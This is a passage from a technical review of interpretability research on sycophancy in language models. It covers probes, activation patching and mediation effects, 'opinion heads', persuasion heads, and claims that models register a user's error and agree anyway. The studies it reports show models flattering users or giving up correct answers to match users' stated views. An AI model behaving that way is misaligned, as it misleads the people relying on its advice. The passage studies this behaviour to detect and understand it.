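| Model | Tested on | Probe trained on same type | Probe trained on other type | Text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
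| Gemma 3 12B | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinion | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

For Gemma, the words of the reply were almost as informative as the activations. The probes had a larger advantage for Llama, especially on opinions, but it was still at most 0.08. Reading the reply could therefore show nearly as well whether these models have given in. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), which probes models that reason in writing, reports that a vocabulary baseline did little better than chance, at 50–56%. But that baseline only checked for the word "user", so we don't know how much a full text classifier could have detected.

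Most sycophancy experiments use factual questions, but the manager's question is closer to an opinion, so it matters whether a probe trained on factual conversations also works on opinions. In Gemma, it works almost as well. In Llama, the same kind of probe has an AUC of only 0.61 on opinions, not far above chance, so a researcher who relied on it could easily miss deference in an answer about delegation.

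Differences in wording might explain part of this. If Gemma apologises in similar words in both types of conversation and Llama does not, probes that rely on wording would transfer in Gemma and fail in Llama. A transfer test of the text-only classifier would have helped to settle this, but Baez and colleagues report none. They also added difference-of-means directions to the activations while the models replied. In Llama, the direction from opinion conversations changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by up to 59 percentage points, compared with 19 for the factual direction. In Gemma, the two directions were about equally effective. This suggests a real difference in how the two models produce these replies, although two models are too few to say which pattern is typical.

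A detector can also generalise well to new topics while tracking the wrong part of sycophancy. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) started from Llama 3.1 8B's neutral replies to people who describe themselves and then ask a multiple-choice question. They had the model rewrite each reply into three progressively more sycophantic versions and three progressively less sycophantic ones, giving seven levels including the neutral reply. They then broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses each activation as a combination of a few of its 65,536 learned features. They kept the features whose average strength never fell at any step from the neutral reply toward either extreme.

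A simple classifier on these features distinguished the most sycophantic, neutral and least sycophantic replies with 98.3% accuracy. It did at least as well on new scenarios about each of three topics: culture, non-US policy and office life. A comparison classifier that did not use the graded levels to select features also reached 98.3% on the original data, but its accuracy fell to between 90% and 96.7% on the new scenarios.

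However, the features mostly track flattery. Their combined strength correlated at 0.75 with ratings of overt flattery and 0.69 with positive sentiment, but at only 0.03 with conformity to the user's beliefs, below the average of 0.11 for randomly chosen features. The rewriting procedure probably explains this. Asking for more sycophancy raised the flattery rating from 1.2 to the maximum of 4, while belief conformity fell from 1.56 in the neutral replies to 0.96 in the most sycophantic ones. The detector would probably flag a reply that called the manager a visionary but advised against her plan, and would probably miss a curt "yes" that the model gave only because she was in favour.

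### From encoding to reliance

A high probe score is good evidence that the model encodes the user's view if the researcher varied that view independently of the answer, tested the probe on new topics and found that it beat suitable baselines. It means a simple classifier can read the view from the activations at that layer and position, in that version of the model and on similar prompts. A low score is weaker evidence that the view is absent, since the model may encode it in a form the probe cannot use. When one of their probes failed to train reliably, Han and colleagues warned against concluding that the information was missing.

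As with the résumé program, even a perfect probe score does not establish that the model relies on the information the probe reads. Genadi and colleagues found that a probe can be highly accurate even when pushing activations along its direction does not reduce sycophancy. Without intervention, Gemma abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers when challenged. Pushing the most predictive attention heads away from sycophancy lowered this to 34.4%. Doing the same to the residual stream, where the best probe was 99.6% accurate, left it at 41.2%, and pushing the feed-forward activations raised it to 43.9%.

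Those failures show that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much its direction influences the answer. They do not prove that the model doesn't use what the probes detected, because a push along a probe's direction can be too weak to change the answer or so strong that it garbles the text, as some did in these experiments.

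## How activation patching measures what a component contributes

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in the user's stated view, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and measures how much the answer changes. When researchers instead push an activation along a probe's direction, they must choose how hard to push, and that choice can determine the result. Patching avoids this choice because the model itself computed the copied activation.

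The reasoning comes from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to work out how a cause produces its effect. Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought this approach to language models by treating neurons and attention heads as mediators. The approach suits models better than patients because a researcher can run the same model on both prompts and give any component the value it had in either run, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

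Researchers studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. After "The man said that", it gave "she" 2.4% and "he" 31.5%, so the logit difference between "he" and "she" rose from about −2.0 to 2.6. They then looked for the components responsible for such effects. In a second set of sentences, where changing "she" to "he" alters how GPT-2 finishes the sentence, 10 well-chosen attention heads accounted for as much of the effect as all 144 together.

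### Two prompts and a patched run

For the manager, the researcher writes two prompts that differ in one word. In one she says "I favour letting the AI decide", and in the other "I oppose letting the AI decide". Both end with the opening of the reply, "My recommendation is to", so that the next word can be "delegate" or "keep", as in keeping the decision with people. The outcome is logit(delegate) − logit(keep). The experiment then takes three runs:

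1. Run the model on the "favour" prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the "oppose" prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the "oppose" prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the stored output from the first run. Let the later layers compute as usual, and record the new logit difference.

Repeating the third run for each component in turn shows which ones carry the influence of her view. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

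The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. Researchers who patch only at the last token can use prompts of different lengths. Chen and colleagues, for example, compare a prompt that contains an opinion with a shorter one that doesn't.

Some earlier studies created the second prompt by adding random noise to the vector of a key word. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend replacing the word with a comparable one. They tested both methods on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Certain heads normally give the right name 0.58 of their attention. After a swap, they favored the other name in the same way, but after noise they gave the two names similar attention, 0.26 and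 0.21. The noise apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information.

### Direct and indirect effects

Let Y(x, M(x′)) be the logit difference when the prompt states view x and component M has the value it takes under view x′. With two views there are four combinations. Suppose they come out like this:

| | M as in the "oppose" run | M as in the "favour" run |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt says "oppose" | −1.0 | 0.2 |
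| Prompt says "favour" | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The top-left and bottom-right cells are ordinary runs, and the other two are patched. Three quantities follow:

total effect = Y(favour, M(favour)) − Y(oppose, M(oppose)) = 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0

indirect effect = Y(oppose, M(favour)) − Y(oppose, M(oppose)) = 0.2 − (−1.0) = 1.2

direct effect = Y(favour, M(oppose)) − Y(oppose, M(oppose)) = 0.5 − (−1.0) = 1.5

The indirect effect is how much the model's recommendation changes when we leave the prompt unchanged but give the component the activation it would have if the manager were in favour. The direct effect is how much the recommendation changes when the prompt says she is in favour but the component keeps its original activation.

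The researcher can also patch in the other direction, by putting the "oppose" activation into the "favour" run. This lowers the logit difference from 2.0 to 0.5. The drop of 1.5 is half of the total effect, whereas the first patch added only 1.2.

The gap of 0.3 is an interaction between the component and the rest of the model. Let c be 1 if the component has its "favour" value and 0 if not, and let r be 1 if the prompt says "favour" and 0 if not. This formula reproduces all four cells:

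Y = −1.0 + 1.2c + 1.5r + 0.3cr

The last term contributes only when c and r are both 1. Patching into the "oppose" run, where r is 0, therefore adds only 1.2, while patching into the "favour" run removes both the 1.2 and the 0.3. An interaction like this could arise if a later head passed on the component's signal more strongly when it also picked up the word "favour" from the prompt.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that such interactions can occur at any component of a transformer, because the residual stream always carries information around the component to the later layers, which can combine the two. They calculate the interaction directly from the four runs:

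interaction = Y(favour, M(favour)) − Y(oppose, M(favour)) − Y(favour, M(oppose)) + Y(oppose, M(oppose)) = 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.3

The total effect is then the sum 1.2 + 1.5 + 0.3. The sign of a small interaction means little, since it can depend on the scale. As probabilities of "delegate" over "keep", the four cells are 27%, 55%, 62% and 88%. On that scale the first patch adds 28 points and the second removes 26, so the interaction is slightly negative.

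The names of these quantities also vary. Vig and colleagues use "natural indirect effect" for the quantity that equals 1.2 here, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues use it for the one that equals 1.5. Two papers could therefore report different indirect effects for the same head even if their underlying measurements agree.

### What each direction tests

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions test different claims. Putting the "favour" activation into the "oppose" run tests whether that activation is sufficient to produce the effect. Putting the "oppose" activation into the "favour" run tests whether the component's normal value is necessary to maintain the effect. They call the first denoising and the second noising, names which assume that one prompt is clean and the other corrupted, but neither of the manager's prompts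 is the clean one.

The two tests can disagree completely. Suppose two heads, A and B, each register whether she is in favour. One model might recommend delegation only if both heads register it, and another might do so if either head does:

| How the heads combine | Patching A's "favour" value into the "oppose" run | Patching A's "oppose" value into the "favour" run |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads needed | Adds 0 | Removes 3.0 |
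| Either head is enough | Adds 3.0 | Removes 0 |

A researcher who patched in only one direction would miss head A in one of these two models. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* gives a medical example that matches the first row, taken from Pearl and Mackenzie. A drug activates proteins in the body, and the drug and the proteins then attack the disease together. Neither works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug cures people.

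In the first row of the table, the relevant information is in head A, but the patched output doesn't change. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, overlooks this possibility when it states that an unchanged output means the relevant information was somewhere else in the model.

A positive result for sufficiency can be misleading when the component is late in the model. Such a component receives the results of earlier layers. Even if it only passes on a decision they computed, copying its activation will transfer that decision and make the component look sufficient by itself.

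How much the direction matters depends on the prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by each measure and compared the rankings. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings were almost identical (correlation 0.996). On the John-and-Mary sentences, the correlation was 0.919 when they swapped the names and 0.509 when they replaced every name. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation on the John-and-Mary task fell as low as 0.15. The manager's prompts differ by only one word, but "oppose" may change much of what the model computes afterwards, so patching in both directions is safer than assuming the interaction is small.

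### The normalised logit difference

A patched logit difference of 0.2 means little without the results of the two ordinary runs. Researchers therefore convert it to a score that is 0 if the patch changed nothing and 1 if it fully reproduced the run from which the activation came. The simplest such score is a straight-line function of the logit difference, αY + β. For a patch into the "oppose" run, the two conditions are:

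α × (−1.0) + β = 0 and α × 2.0 + β = 1

Subtracting the first from the second gives 3α = 1, so α and β are both 1/3. The same steps with any two runs give the general formula:

normalised logit difference = (Y patched − Y receiving run) / (Y source run − Y receiving run)

For the first patch this is (0.2 + 1.0) / (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.4. For the patch in the other direction it is (0.5 − 2.0) / (−1.0 − 2.0) = 0.5. So the component can produce 40% of the total effect by itself in the "oppose" run, and replacing it removes 50% of the effect in the "favour" run.

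The score can fall below 0 or above 1. A negative score means the patch moved the answer away from the source run, as might happen if a head makes the model less likely to agree with whatever view the user states. Measuring probabilities can miss such heads. Zhang and Nanda failed to detect one of two known opposing heads in GPT-2 when they measured the probability of the correct name, because that probability was only 3% in the receiving run and had little room to fall. They detected both heads when they measured the logit difference.

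Dividing by the total effect can give misleading scores when that effect is small. Suppose the researcher adds a question about bus timetables, on which the user's view shifts the logit difference by only 0.1 and the patch shifts it by 0.2. The score for that question is 2.0, and averaging it with the 0.4 from hiring gives 1.2, which would mean the component carried more than the whole effect. Adding up the shifts before dividing gives a more sensible result of (1.2 + 0.2) / (3.0 + 0.1), or about 0.45. Chen and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by keeping only questions on which the stated opinion changes the model's answer, so their scores describe how the opinion takes effect when it does change the answer.

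A patch can also score well by damaging the model. If it left the model unable to choose between "delegate" and "keep", the logit difference would be about 0. In the "oppose" run, the difference would rise by 1.0, for a score of 0.33. In the "favour" run, it would fall by 2.0, for a score of 0.67, which is higher than the component's real score. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the individual logits for this reason. The researcher could also insert the same component's activation from another prompt in which the user opposes delegation. If that raises the score about as much, the manager's enthusiasm did not cause the change.

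Adding up the scores of different components can overstate or understate their joint effect. If one head picks up the manager's view and a second copies the first head's output to the last token, each may score 0.5 for carrying the same half of the effect, so the sum counts that half twice. The sum was far too low when Vig and colleagues patched groups of neurons in GPT-2 small separately. The effects added up to 4.0 on their ratio scale, against 112.3 when they patched all the neurons together. For attention heads, however, the sum was within about 11% of the joint effect.

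### Layers, heads, attention patterns and paths

Researchers usually begin with the residual stream, since a model has far fewer layers than heads. They replace it after a given layer at one token position, often the last. If they replaced it at every position, the later layers would compute exactly what they did in the source run, and the score would always be 1. Replacing it at the last position after an early layer typically has no effect, because attention heads have not yet brought the manager's view there. Replacing it there after the final layer reproduces the source answer completely. The layers where the score rises show roughly where her view begins to influence the last position.

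The next step is to patch the heads in those layers one at a time. A head's output at the last token is a weighted sum over the earlier positions:

head output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

The attention weights α sum to 1 and form the head's attention pattern, while each v is the information the head would copy from that position. Patching the whole output changes both. Patching only the weights tests whether the manager's view has its effect through where the head copies from. Suppose a head copies mostly from the sentence about her two recruiters when she is in favour, and mostly from one about the system's error rate when she is opposed. Patching the weights alone would then carry over much of the effect. Her view would be influencing the advice by changing which facts the advice draws on, which is a subtler kind of deference than repeating her opinion and could be harder to spot in the reply.

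Patching a head affects every later component that reads its output. Path patching isolates one route, from a sending head to a receiving component. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) first runs the model on the original prompt, but gives the sending head its value from the other prompt and freezes the other attention heads at their original values. The researcher saves the value this run produces at the receiving component. In a final run on the original prompt, only the receiver is patched, with its saved value. The change in the logit difference measures the sending head's effect through that route.

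This can separate two arrangements that look the same when a researcher patches whole components. In the first, an early head influences the recommendation only through a later head that copies its signal. In the second, the early head influences the recommendation directly, and the later head reads the signal and strengthens or weakens it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that only the second arrangement has a direct path from the early head to the output.

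In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) turned this into a test of whether an explanation is complete. The researcher lists the paths that supposedly matter, feeds every other path a different input, and checks how closely the output matches the original. They tried it on a standard account of how two attention heads in a small two-layer model continue a phrase from earlier in the text. The account explained only 28.2% of the heads' effect, and adding further paths raised this to 48.6%, which shows that an explanation can include the right heads and still leave out most of how they work together.

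### How the comparison prompt decides what patching finds

Patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian translation finds components that deal with the language. The manager's prompt offers similar choices:

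| What differs between the prompts | What patching traces |
|---|---|
| She favours or opposes delegation | The direction of her view |
| She or her deputy favours delegation | Whose view it is |
| She has two recruiters or ten | Her constraints |
| "Delegate" is option A or option B | The letter of the answer |

Activation patching can't detect the influence of anything that is the same in both prompts. The model may depend heavily on the four thousand applications, but they appear in both the "favour" and the "oppose" prompt, so copying a component that responds only to them changes nothing. The 3.0 in the example is therefore the effect of reversing her view, not a measure of how much the merits contributed to the recommendation. To measure that, the researcher would need a pair of prompts that differ only in what they say about the recruiters, and another pair that differ only in the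 evidence about the software.

A small change to the comparison prompt can change which components patching finds. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", patching detected only one of the three main heads that copy the right name into the answer. When they instead replaced the first "John" and the first "Mary" with random names, using the same model and task, nearly every version of the method found all three.

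Chen and colleagues use a second comparison to separate components that carry the user's opinion from those that select an answer. Both comparisons use multiple-choice questions. In the first, the user endorses a wrong option and the model switches to its letter. In the second, nobody states an opinion, but the researchers swap the letters of the correct option and a wrong one, so the model correctly changes its answer letter. Components that matter in both comparisons probably help select or output the answer. Those that matter only in the first are better candidates for carrying the opinion.

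A change to the prompt can also introduce more than the researcher intended. The activation from the "oppose" run may contain both the user's view and an inference that such software has failed her before. Patching then transfers both, and the score doesn't show how much of the effect came from each.

### Locating a component and interpreting it

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define localization as finding which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, and add that "it does not consider what computations they perform." A head with a score of 0.5 in the manager's case might carry the information that she favours delegation, that the software has probably worked for her, or that the answer is about to be "delegate". It might carry only the positive tone of her message. Each of these can differ between the two runs, so the score is compatible with all of them.

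Attention heads with large indirect effects can behave differently from one another, and their scores alone don't show how. Vig and colleagues examined the three heads with the largest indirect effects for one sentence about a nurse and a farmer. One head attended to the person whom the stereotype suggests, another to the words after that person, and the third to the other person.

After patching has located a head, one way to interpret it is to train a probe on its output, as Chen and colleagues do. Patching shows that the head's output affects the answer, and the probe shows what a classifier can read from that output. Together they don't show which information affects the answer, because the output can contain several pieces of information and the later layers may use only one of them.

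A further patching experiment can test whether the head carries the manager's view or the letter the model is about to write. The researcher labels "delegate" as A and "keep" as B in one prompt, and reverses the letters in another. The researcher then takes the head's activation from the first prompt, where the manager favours delegating, and inserts it into the second, where she opposes it. If the head carries her view, the patch should make B more likely, because B now stands for delegation. If it carries the letter, the patch should make A more likely, which would show that the head comes too late in the process to reveal how her view influenced the recommendation.

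## What patching experiments show about stated opinions

Patching experiments on stated opinions have mostly used factual questions with known answers. A typical prompt asks an exam question, lists four options and adds that the user believes the answer is B, when it is D. Because the user is always wrong, researchers can tell when the opinion has misled the model. But a manager who asks for a recommendation about delegation may already have the right view, so the experiments are better evidence of how an opinion affects the model's answer than of whether it should.

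### Patching a finished answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven models of about 7 billion parameters on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They asked each question on its own, then again after a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong option. The models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1%. This figure overstates how often the opinion changed a correct answer to a wrong one, because it includes questions the model would have got wrong anyway.

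The researchers used the logit lens to find where the opinion took effect. This method converts the residual stream to logits after each layer, as if the model had stopped there. In Llama 3.1 8B, the runs with and without the opinion looked alike for the first ten layers and separated at around layers 16 to 19. The researchers then patched the layer where the two runs' predictions differed most. They give this as layer 32 for Llama, although elsewhere they put the peak near layer 23. Copying the activation from the run without the opinion into the run with it cut Llama's agreement by 36%. The reverse patch raised agreement to 47% on prompts that contained no opinion. They conclude that late-layer representations "causally produce sycophancy".

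However, Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 layers, so a patch after the last one replaces the finished answer, whatever had changed it. If a researcher rewrote the question so that B became correct, and the model switched to B, the same patch would bring back D. The patch therefore probably just carried over finished answers. The 47% also fits this explanation, since Llama agreed with users 46% to 49% of the time in related tests where they stated an opinion and described their expertise.

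Tracing how the user's opinion changed the answer requires patching earlier layers and comparing the results with a case in which the answer changes for some other reason.

### Separating the opinion from the answer

Chen and colleagues did both with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They started with 2,476 MMLU questions in science, medicine and engineering, and kept those that passed four screens:

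1. The model answers correctly when nobody states an opinion.
2. If the correct option swaps letters with any of the wrong ones, the model follows the correct text to its new letter.
3. If the texts swap places and the letters stay put, the model again follows the correct text.
4. At least one wrong opinion makes the model prefer the user's option to the correct one.

The second and third screens exclude questions on which the model has merely memorised a letter. The fourth keeps only questions on which the model gave in to a wrong opinion. For Llama, these were 32.8% of the questions that passed the first three screens. If several wrong opinions changed the answer, the experiment used the one with the strongest effect.

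The results therefore don't explain why Llama kept its answer on the other two-thirds of the questions. The opinion may have reached the same components but been too weak to change the answer, or it may never have reached them.

Chen and colleagues included a label-swap control, a comparison that Wang and colleagues lacked. Suppose the model answers D in the plain run. It switches to B in the opinion run because the user says the answer is B, and in the label-swapped run because the correct answer is now labeled B. Chen and colleagues copied the last token's residual stream from the plain run into each of the other two runs, one layer at a time, and measured how far the model returned to D.

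In the label-swapped run, patching Llama had almost no effect before layer 17, where the effect jumped, so the last position apparently contains no answer before then. In the opinion run, the effect began to rise at about layer 12, where the logit lens still gives each of the four letters a probability of about 25%. The patch must be removing something that influences the answer but is not yet an answer. Chen and colleagues call the earlier stage opinion registration and the later one answer retrieval. The logit lens detects only answer retrieval, which helps explain why Wang and colleagues placed the effect of the opinion so late.

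The plain prompt in this experiment leaves out the opinion and puts no other sentence in its place, so the early effect could in principle come from adding any sentence at all. Chen and colleagues' findings on individual attention heads make this unlikely.

### Heads that carry the opinion

Chen and colleagues repeated both patches on one head at a time. From layer 17 onward, the heads that mattered in the opinion run also mattered in the label-swapped run (r = 0.85). These heads seem to retrieve the answer regardless of what determined it. In earlier layers, the correlation was only 0.26, and a small group of heads mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Chen and colleagues call the strongest heads in this group "opinion heads".

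In Llama, patching four opinion heads reduced the share of questions on which the model adopted the user's answer from 100% to 13.5%. The signal was more spread out in the other two models. Patching ten heads left the rate at 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma.

Probes on the heads' outputs support the distinction. When the user states an opinion, the output of the opinion heads reveals which option the user named, but is much less informative about which option is correct. If these heads were responding only to the presence of an extra sentence, their output would not depend on the option named. The output of the answer retrieval heads reveals the option the model is about to choose, so a probe there would mostly detect that choice.

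The opinion heads might contain the user's answer or only a pointer to it. Chen and colleagues tested this by pairing unrelated trivia questions, each with its own false opinion, and copying a head's output from one to the other. Suppose the user wrongly answers "Mozart" to the first question, and the second is about rivers. A head that contains the answer should make "Mozart" more likely in the second prompt, whereas a pointer such as "the answer the user named" should have little effect on how likely "Mozart" is. The answer retrieval heads made the first question's wrong answer substantially more likely. The opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect, so they seem to carry mostly pointers. In the manager's case, such heads might carry something like "the course she prefers", which later layers would turn into "delegate".

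Ablation gave similar results. Setting a single head's output to zero restored the correct answer on up to 44% of the questions in Llama, and lost at most 6% of the correct answers when the user gave no opinion. The best single head restored 16.0% in Mistral and 17.8% in Gemma, with losses of about 5% or less. Removing several heads eliminated most of the agreement in Llama with little further loss. Ablation is less selective than patching because it removes everything the head does, while patching changes only what differs between the two prompts.

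Every opinion in the experiment is wrong, so these accuracy figures can't show whether a model without its opinion heads would still take a user's correct opinion into account.

### Other ways of stating a view, and bare doubt

If the opinion heads only copied a letter from the user's sentence, they would be of little interest for advice. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the head patching with other kinds of prompt and compared the early heads' effects with those in the original experiment. The results for Llama were:

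| What the user does | Correlation with original effects | Top ten heads in common |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong answer to a question without options | 0.85 | 8 |
| Rejects the model's first answer and names another | 0.73 | 8 |
| Describes a wrong option without using its words | 0.86 | 8 |
| Doubts the model's answer without naming another | 0.27 | 4 |

In the most informative variation, the user describes the answer as the lightest and most abundant element instead of saying "hydrogen". The description shares no content words with the option, so the heads can't be finding the option by matching words. The heads also failed a standard test for induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time.

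When the user only expressed doubt, as in "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the heads involved were largely different from those involved when the user named an answer. Some of them made the model less likely to switch when the user named an answer, but more likely to switch when the user only expressed doubt. Probes could read the model's original, correct answer from several of these heads, and Chen and colleagues infer that the heads suppress it. The probe evidence is weak, because the model's first answer is already in the conversation and a head could simply be copying it. The patching evidence is better, because restoring the heads' earlier outputs helped bring back the correct answer.

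Genadi and colleagues, whose probes predicted whether a model would give in, used only bare doubt, so the heads they found may have little to do with how a model treats someone who, like the manager, says what she favours. Models also differ in how they respond to doubt. Doubt changed Llama's answer on 38.6% of eligible questions but Gemma's on only 0.8%, which left too few cases to analyse Gemma's heads.

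### How persuasion redirects attention

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied what happens when a user argues for a wrong answer instead of only stating it. Before listing the options, the user makes a logical, emotional or credibility-based case for one of them and adds, "I'm sure you'll agree that this is the answer." The four models they tested switched from a correct answer to the user's in 30% to 55% of cases, even though the system message told them to prioritize accuracy over agreement.

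The head-patching experiments used cases in which the model had clearly switched to the user's answer. In Llama 3 8B, one head out of 1,024, in layer 17, had by far the largest effect. Restoring its output from a run with a neutral user raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.3 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the next best head. Restoring only its attention weights, and leaving the copied information alone, raised it by 42.1 points. So the user's argument mainly changes where the head copies from, shifting it from the end of the correct option's text to the end of the option the user argued for.

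Sun and colleagues then traced what redirects the head. Heads in earlier layers attend to key words in the user's argument and alter the model's representations of the options. One direction in those representations acts roughly like a tag marking the option to choose. They could steer the head toward any of the four options by changing the tag's strength. When they held the later head's attention fixed, changes to the earlier layers had much less effect on the answer.

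This fits well with the results of Chen and colleagues, who found that answer retrieval also began at layer 17 in a later Llama model with the same number of layers. But the opinion seems to reach that stage in different ways. Sun and colleagues describe earlier heads that mark the options, while Chen and colleagues describe opinion heads that write a pointer at the last token.

The order of the prompt might explain the difference. Attention heads can only copy from earlier positions. The users in Sun and colleagues' prompts argue their case before the options appear, so the argument can affect how the model represents the options. An opinion that comes after the options, as in at least one of Chen and colleagues' prompts, can't affect those representations. Neither team tested this by moving the opinion. If the explanation is right, moving the manager's view from the start of her message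 to the end might change which heads carry it.

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the same heads affect the answer when the model is justified in changing it. They used questions that the model could not answer from a short, ambiguous story, and paired each with a longer version that made the answer clear. They then copied head outputs from the run with the longer story into the run with the short one. The layer-17 head in Llama again had the largest effect, and patching it alone produced the justified answer in 44.6% of cases. The persuasion head in Gemma 3 12B also ranked first, at 47.4%. In Qwen3 4B, the two persuasion heads ranked first and third, but patching either one alone rarely changed the answer (6.0% and 1.4% of cases).

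The same head can therefore carry both good reasons and bad ones. If it mattered in the manager's case, she would learn that something in her message affected the model's choice, but not whether it was her enthusiasm or her two recruiters. Heads in earlier layers might separate the two more clearly. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their opinion heads also respond to evidence, so it is too early to treat those heads as a marker of deference.

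### Whether the model notices the error

A model that agrees with a false claim may have failed to recognise it as false, or may have recognised it and agreed anyway. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues for the second explanation, using twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, a user states an answer, which is wrong half the time, and asks "Am I correct?" In another, the model must judge whether a statement is true or false, without a user proposing an answer. For each attention head, Pandey measured how much the average output differed between right and wrong answers in the first set, and between true and false statements in the second.

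The heads with the largest differences were often the same in both sets. Depending on the model, 40% to 87% of the top heads overlapped, whereas about one head would overlap by chance. Heads that differed when Pandey instructed the model to lie also overlapped with these, though usually less.

In Gemma 2 2B, setting the 13 shared heads to zero raised agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on the true-or-false questions hardly changed (69% to 70%). Pandey concludes that when these models are sycophantic, "they register the error and agree anyway."

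Chen and colleagues object that the user states an opinion in both kinds of prompt, so comparing them cancels out the model's general response to opinions and leaves the difference between true and false ones. The heads therefore "likely reflect truthfulness rather than opinion". This is a serious objection to treating these heads as the reason the model agrees, but it does little to weaken the claim that models register errors, because heads that respond to truth would support that claim. The Gemma result also suggests that these heads don't cause agreement. Removing them made the model agree more, as one would expect if they help it to disagree, whereas removing Chen and colleagues' opinion heads made models agree less.

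The claim about registering errors also has a gap. Gemma rejected 72% of the false claims, so the average difference between true and false could come mostly from cases where it noticed the error and said so. The claim needs evidence from cases where the model agreed with the user's error. The best such evidence is from Qwen3 8B, which agreed with every false claim in Pandey's held-out test. A probe trained to tell whether the user was right could still distinguish true statements from false ones in the other set of prompts, with an AUC of 0.85. So at least one model encodes something closely related to an error while agreeing with it.

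Zeroing the shared heads in Qwen3 8B lowered agreement by 61 points, the opposite of what happened in Gemma. The model's accuracy on the true-or-false questions was 50% both before and after, no better than guessing, so the unchanged score is no evidence that its knowledge was intact. A model that answers yes to every "Am I correct?" may also just tend to say yes, rather than defer to the user. Attributing the same answers to someone else, or to no one, would help separate these explanations.

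The method for ranking heads also matters, because a head's output can differ greatly without the answer depending on it. Pandey checked the overlap on three of the smaller models by patching one head at a time. The two tasks still shared 10 of their top 15 heads in Gemma 2 2B and 11 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B, where the first method had found an overlap of 21 out of 32.

Pandey also looked for signs that a model first reaches the correct answer and then overrides it. He used the logit lens to compare cases where the model agreed with a false claim with cases where it didn't. In Gemma 2 2B, the gap between the two was widest about three-quarters of the way through the model and then narrowed, which he interprets as a sign of a late override. But if the model had recognised the error equally well in both kinds of case, the gap should have stayed small until the override began.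 The wide gap before then suggests that the model was already treating them differently. In Llama 3.1 70B, the gap was widest at the final layer, so it showed no late narrowing.

### What survives retraining

To see what changes when developers train a model to be less sycophantic, Pandey compares Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta made from the same base model but with updated later training. Agreement with false claims fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Removing a sycophancy direction from the activations raised agreement by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 points in the newer one.

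Pandey then retrained two smaller models on pairs of replies, rewarding them for correcting users who were wrong and agreeing with users who were right. Agreement with false claims fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral 7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma 2 2B. A probe trained on the user prompts still detected false statements about as well as before, with its AUC going from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. As a control, he trained the models on the same prompts with the preferences shuffled, which changed the AUC by 0.002 or less.

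Pandey interprets this as training that hides the sycophancy circuit without removing it. The results fit a less worrying explanation at least as well. If the shared heads help a model detect false claims, a model that has learned to correct users needs them more, and there is no reason for training to remove them. The larger effect in Llama 3.3 could then mean that the newer model relies more on detecting errors, so losing this ability affects it more. Even after the intervention, Llama 3.3 agreed with about 30% of false claims, less than the older model did with no intervention.

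Pandey's test with contested opinions, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza", is closer to the manager's question. Many of the heads that ranked highly for factual errors also ranked highly for opinions, but the direction they produced was nearly unrelated. Zeroing these heads had small effects that differed in sign between models. Whether to delegate hiring is partly a factual question, but to the extent that it is a matter of judgement, the model may have no error to detect.

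### The dispute over claimed expertise

A rational adviser should usually give more weight to an expert's opinion than to a beginner's, so if a model agrees more with experts, some of that agreement might be sensible updating. Wang and colleagues report that expertise makes almost no difference, while Joswin and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, conclude that models do respond to it in a graded way.

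Wang and colleagues had users introduce themselves with phrases such as "As a Novice in High-school Statistics" before giving a wrong answer. They also tried a version in which the opinion belongs to a third person whom the prompt describes in the same way. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the wrong answer:

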